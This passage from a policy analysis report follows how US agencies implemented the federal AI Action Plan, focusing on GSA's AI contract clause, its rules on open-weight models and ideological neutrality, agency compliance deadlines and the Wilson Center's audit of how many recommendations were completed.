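Nvidia argued that developers in this position could not meet the flowdown requirements, which would exclude their models from government work. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote that this would be "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends". He cited a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, called for protecting open-weight models. They wrote that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that open ones help customers avoid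 depending on a single supplier. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flowdown to open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026).

Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. It also argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule and urged the agency to withdraw this one. FedScoop (2026) reported that Menaka Kalaskar, who heads Palantir's US government legal and contracting team, had already warned at GSA's listening session on 14 July that agencies might have to buy AI through contracts outside GSA.

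Each company has a reasonable case, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been responsible for an open model on a Palantir-style platform. This is difficult to resolve partly because the same clause covers data protection and political neutrality. The platform handles the data, so it is the obvious party to protect it. The developer has the most control over the model's slant, though a platform can still choose another model or change the system prompt. Tillipman's complaint about competing agendas in the March draft therefore also applied to the June draft.

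### The version in force

On 28 September, without waiting for a formal rule, GSA added the clause to a memo of "class deviations", which are approved departures from its published acquisition regulation. The memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), is by GSA's senior procurement executive. It lets contracting staff use such text immediately and requires them to use it from a listed date. The text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that the clause would take effect on 19 October. Officers could decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

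The final text covers AI that the government buys. It no longer applies to a contractor's internal tools unless the government receives or uses them or the contracting officer decides otherwise, which addresses the concern about consultants. But GSA widened the clause to expressly cover AI-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft had exempted models built into word processors.

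GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position on responsibility, which Andrews had summed up as "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It dropped the four roles and limited the flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that only publishes its weights should usually fall outside it. Palantir got less of what it wanted, since the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

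GSA exempted "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, from the flowdown of rules on foreign control. Open-source components are also exempt, but models with only their weights published are not. The distinction makes some sense for security, because outsiders cannot inspect an open-weight model's training data for signs of tampering. However, many developers that call their models open publish only the weights.

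Tillipman had more success with her proposal at the July session, which was to protect records of AI use that reveal how the government operates, even if only in combination. GSA included a very similar definition of "government usage context". For example, a log showing that an agency had suddenly begun asking about one country could qualify, even if each question was harmless.

The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on 6 November through Refresh 34, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA appears not to have revised the clause again by early December. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, was still to come, and as of October GSA had given no date for it.

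### From "unbiased" to "accurate"

The Unbiased AI Principles changed more than almost anything else in the clause, and not always in the same direction.

| Version | Contractor's duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Suspension until the problem is fixed; decommissioning costs after termination for cause, with no cap |
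| June draft | "Ensure" that the model follows the principles | Suspension until the problem is fixed; decommissioning costs if the contractor fails to fix a violation after written notice, up to a percentage of contract value set by the contracting officer |
| October text | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model give priority to accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs after termination for cause, up to 25% of the affected order |

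GSA's March wording was stricter than Trump's order in one way, because it banned intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments without the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see. It also restored DEI as the example of a dogma, which OMB's December memo had omitted. But the qualifier "commercial efforts" gave vendors some leeway. In its article, FedScoop left out this qualifier and wrote that contractors would have to "ensure" truthfulness, which became accurate only in June.

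In June GSA removed the qualifier and the reference to DEI. It also listed ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government could test a model with its own benchmarks and had to disclose them only if it penalised a contractor over the results. Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026) reported an industry view that the principles were "a very mushy term" and that the undisclosed tests added to the difficulty. BSA, a software industry group, said the principles were infeasible to implement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, told GSA that companies using someone else's model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". This is a strong objection to the word "ensure", because even a developer cannot be certain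 how its model will answer every political question.

By October, GSA had removed the explicit duty of neutrality and the ban on partisan judgments. The remaining duty resembles the truth-seeking principle. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah", Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* on 6 October. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually, but that the executive order still limited what GSA could do. Agencies still have to buy models that follow both principles, and OMB still expects contracts to include terms on them. An agency that uses GSA's clause may therefore need to add a term on neutrality.

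Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing for bias but said the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the text a significant improvement, with less opportunity for "political weaponization", though he thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation saw "many improvements" but also several areas that could keep technology companies out of government work. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will, and Microsoft declined to comment.

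The financial penalty is now small for the cheapest deals. On a 42-cent order, GSA's price for Grok, a 25% cap would limit the penalty to about ten cents. Losing government business would matter much more to a vendor. The clause also requires contractors to report within seven days any change that materially increases a model's bias or weakens its safeguards. This could include a system prompt change like the one apparently behind Grok's posts in July 2025.

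The government's power to suspend a model has grown, even as the duty of neutrality has narrowed. The June wording let the government suspend use only until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues". The October wording allows suspension "at any time" and doesn't mention that condition. An official who disliked a model's politics could try to suspend it without first proving that it was biased.

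## How implementation was tracked and what the record shows

FedScoop covered the rest of the Action Plan much as it covered Grok and the GSA clause, in separate news stories. Its *Trump AI Action Plan* tag page lists headlines and summaries for some of them but has no scorecard of the plan's 90-odd actions. CSET came closer to one with an online tracker that lists the plan's key provisions, the offices responsible for them and the type of action each one calls for.

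In early June 2026 the tag page showed ten items. Two read as opinion pieces. In one, two former senators argued that energy is the key to the AI race with China, and the other advised agency leaders to start with people instead of platforms. The other eight were news, but some had little to do with the plan's tasks. One covered the Genesis Mission, a separate presidential order for a shared scientific AI platform, and two covered lawmakers' efforts to protect workers. None of the ten was about Grok or the GSA clause, so a reader relying on the tag would have missed some of FedScoop's most detailed reporting.

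The reporters mostly interviewed officials and looked for documents that agencies had to publish. This works well for finding delays that no press office would announce, but less well for measuring overall progress, because a task that produces no news doesn't get covered, whether or not the agency has finished it.

### Counting the compliance plans

FedScoop came closest to a systematic count in autumn 2025, when its reporters looked for the AI compliance plans and AI strategies that agencies were supposed to publish by 30 September. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reported about 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. The reporters found neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown in their replies, and the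 Justice and Defense departments said they were working to post documents later.

Some agencies caught up after the count. A list kept by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, dates the health department's documents to 4 December 2025 and the Defense Department's strategy to 9 January 2026.

These documents are only indirect evidence about the Action Plan. OMB required them in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memo issued three months before the White House released the plan. An agency could publish a thorough compliance plan without starting any of its Action Plan tasks, or miss the September deadline while still working on them.

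The documents are more useful on what holds agencies back. The most common barriers were poor access to data and inadequate IT infrastructure. Agencies also reported shortages of money and of staff with AI skills, and the barriers were largely the same as in the previous year's plans. The Energy Department repeated its 2024 complaints almost word for word, including one that staff could not use the latest AI tools while the services waited for a federal security authorisation. Such delays directly hinder the Action Plan's goal of giving frontier language models to every employee who could benefit. At least seven agencies mentioned GSA, its USAi platform or its OneGov deals, so other agencies were considering GSA's offers in their planning, though the tools had not necessarily reached their staff.

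FedScoop also checked the plans for waivers of the safeguards that OMB requires for "high-impact" AI, which significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these safeguards. Most of the plans described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one, so FedScoop's subheading that "few disclosed using them" overstates the number. Four agencies, including the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), said they had found no use of AI that needed a waiver.

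Agencies may have granted waivers that their compliance plans do not mention. The plans mainly describe procedures, and several agencies did not say whether they had granted any. Waivers are more likely to appear in agencies' annual reporting on their AI uses. The federal instructions for that reporting, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which FedScoop hosts on its site, require agencies to provide information about any waivers they have granted.

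### Three follow-up stories

The Labor Department's AI workforce hub is the clearest example of FedScoop following up on a single task. The White House wanted the department to study how AI affects jobs, with help from federal statistical agencies. In April 2026 Stockton told FedScoop that the hub would open in "the coming months" but could not give a date. He said it would include data that companies had never shared with the government in this way.

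By 10 July the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Walmart, that had promised data and insights. Workday, at whose forum FedScoop conducted its interview, is also a partner. But almost a year after the plan's release, the page still described the hub in the future tense. It is unclear whether the hub opened later in 2026.

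Around the end of 2025, FedScoop reported on an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page about the Clean Air Act and data centres, which includes a section on how builders may be able to "legally avoid requirements". This is a smaller step than the Action Plan's call to simplify or reduce regulations under the act, because the page only explains how to stay outside existing regulations. The page is also separate from the guidance on reusing polluted sites that order 14318 required from EPA.

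Kratsios testified to a House Science subcommittee on 14 January 2026, nearly six months after the plan's release. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), shows that members wanted to examine the plan and prepare legislation on AI research. FedScoop's headline instead covered Kratsios's enthusiasm for Tech Force, a programme to recruit government technologists, and his defence of cuts to science and technology. According to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, he also said the White House was coordinating implementation across the government, and he named three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The review's account of his testimony includes no count of finished tasks.

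### Did agencies meet the March 2026 deadline?

The two departments whose new procurement rules are easiest to find both missed the December memo's deadline of 11 March.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) signed its instruction, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 23 April, six weeks after the deadline, and posted it on 20 May. The instruction came with five new contract clauses, on data and intellectual property, transparency, dependence on a single vendor, testing, and high-impact AI. HUD cited the "woke AI" order and the December memo as reasons for the new rules, but none of the five clauses has truth-seeking or neutrality in its title. The clauses apply only to purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, which is in the thousands of dollars, so they apparently would not cover an order for Grok or any other OneGov model priced at $1 or less.

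The Energy Department issued its *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) on 8 May, 58 days after the deadline. The letter includes a contract clause stricter than OMB's minimum. The clause covers AI systems in general as well as language models, and defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Contractors must test for bias, recheck their systems every year and describe relevant system prompts if the department asks. If a contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or use other remedies, including termination.

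The Energy Department's clause sets no threshold for "systematically", so it doesn't supply the pass mark missing from the December memo. It describes the bias tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who should write them. This matters because Hickok's main objection to the memo was that vendors can evaluate themselves. The clause also doesn't mention the decommissioning costs that Trump's order makes vendors pay.

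Energy's letter is narrower than OMB's December memo in two respects. It applies only where AI is "a predominant function" of what the department is buying, while the memo covers any language model an agency buys. The letter also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. Energy said the principles were complex to apply to research and promised further guidance. The exclusion is understandable for experimental models, but it also leaves out ordinary chatbots that these laboratories buy for their staff.

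GSA had only a nonbinding draft clause by 11 March, the deadline for agencies to have their procedures ready. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* (2026) confirmed that the final version took effect on 19 October, more than seven months later. The Pentagon's memo to its acquisition leaders also became public in October. These cases make it unlikely that agencies generally met the deadline, but they cannot give a compliance rate for the whole government because some agencies may have adopted internal procedures on time without publishing them.

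### Lessons from earlier purchases

Energy and HUD wrote their own clauses, and other agencies could have learned from both. But agencies were poorly prepared to share such lessons, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published on 13 April by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI purchases by GSA, VA and the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and found that none of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. OMB had told agencies in April 2025 to share such knowledge through an online repository run by GSA, but officials said their agencies' policies did not require them to record it.

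In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decided to retire an AI tool for suicide prevention because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra expense. Officials wrote down no lessons from the experience, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, and they don't represent all federal buying. The finding is also based on GAO's review of the four agencies' AI policies, which found no formal requirement to document lessons in any of them. The agencies accepted GAO's recommendations to add one, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* covered the report the day it came out.

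NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the systems are too varied and complex. They were talking about AI testing in general, but a contracting officer who has to decide whether a chatbot is neutral faces the same problem. GAO's finding also affects how much the Action Plan's "procurement toolbox" can achieve, because GSA gave agencies a way to buy the same models, but the agencies weren't reliably telling each other which purchases had worked.

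### The Wilson Center's audit

FedScoop did not make an overall count, but the Wilson Center attempted one. The center's audit divides the plan into 103 recommendations and gives their status as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Kratsios had expected agencies to finish within a year. The audit came five weeks after that year ended and showed that 7% of the recommendations were complete. Using his count of over 90 actions instead of 103 would barely change the percentage.

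An agency may have done work labelled "not publicly verifiable" without announcing it, or may be unable to discuss it for security reasons. In biosecurity, for example, the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rules for enforcing checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and no arrangement by OSTP for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, but it acknowledged that some of this work may not be public. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had used a similar label, "not verifiably implemented", when it tracked Biden's AI order. It applied the label to a requirement if researchers could not find conclusive evidence that agencies had fully carried it out.

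Agencies missed Kratsios's timetable even if they finished all 33 of the recommendations whose status could not be verified. That would bring the total to 40 of 103, or 39%, with the other 63 still unfinished by the Wilson Center's count. However, the timetable came from Kratsios and was not part of the plan.

The Wilson Center counted a recommendation as "completed" when the administration had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a programme. It acknowledged that this measure is limited and noted that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing something. There was much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, improved procurement or brought infrastructure into use.

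Progress on the tasks from July 2025 varied. OSTP published its request for information on regulations that hinder AI in September 2025, which began the review but did not by itself remove any rules. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published several evaluations of Chinese models, but the public record did not show how other agencies used the results. The National AI Research Resource had gone further, supporting more than 600 research teams. The government had not created the financial market for computing power that the plan proposed.

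The plan proposed that agencies weigh a state's "regulatory climate" when they award money, but the administration later put more direct pressure on states over their AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and tied it to federal grants. The following month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy.

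The Wilson Center is sympathetic to the plan. It attributed the lack of finished infrastructure mainly to how hard it has become to build in America, and said it did not mean this as a criticism of the administration. Its low count of completed recommendations is more persuasive because it is inclined to give agencies credit.

### Data-centre permits and AI exports

By late August 2026, agencies had begun to use the faster permitting process under order 14318. The developer QTS's expansion of a Richmond data centre was the first such project covered by FAST-41, the federal fast-track programme, and a technology campus in Ohio followed. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that coverage had shortened permitting times, and two projects would be too few to establish an average.

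The Energy Department identified 16 possible data centre sites on federal land in April 2025, before the Action Plan, and later selected four for a first round. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power generation. The lease was not final, and the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews. The department had also announced about $1.9 billion for power line upgrades, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centres or delivered power that resulted from the plan.

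Order 14320 had produced an export programme, for which the Commerce Department reported 78 applications. As of 27 August, the department had not publicly named any priority export packages. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, had started to organise financing, but neither had announced a commitment to a selected package. Commerce had said it would make its final choices after a review with other agencies, and no applicant can receive the promised priority access to federal financing until it does.
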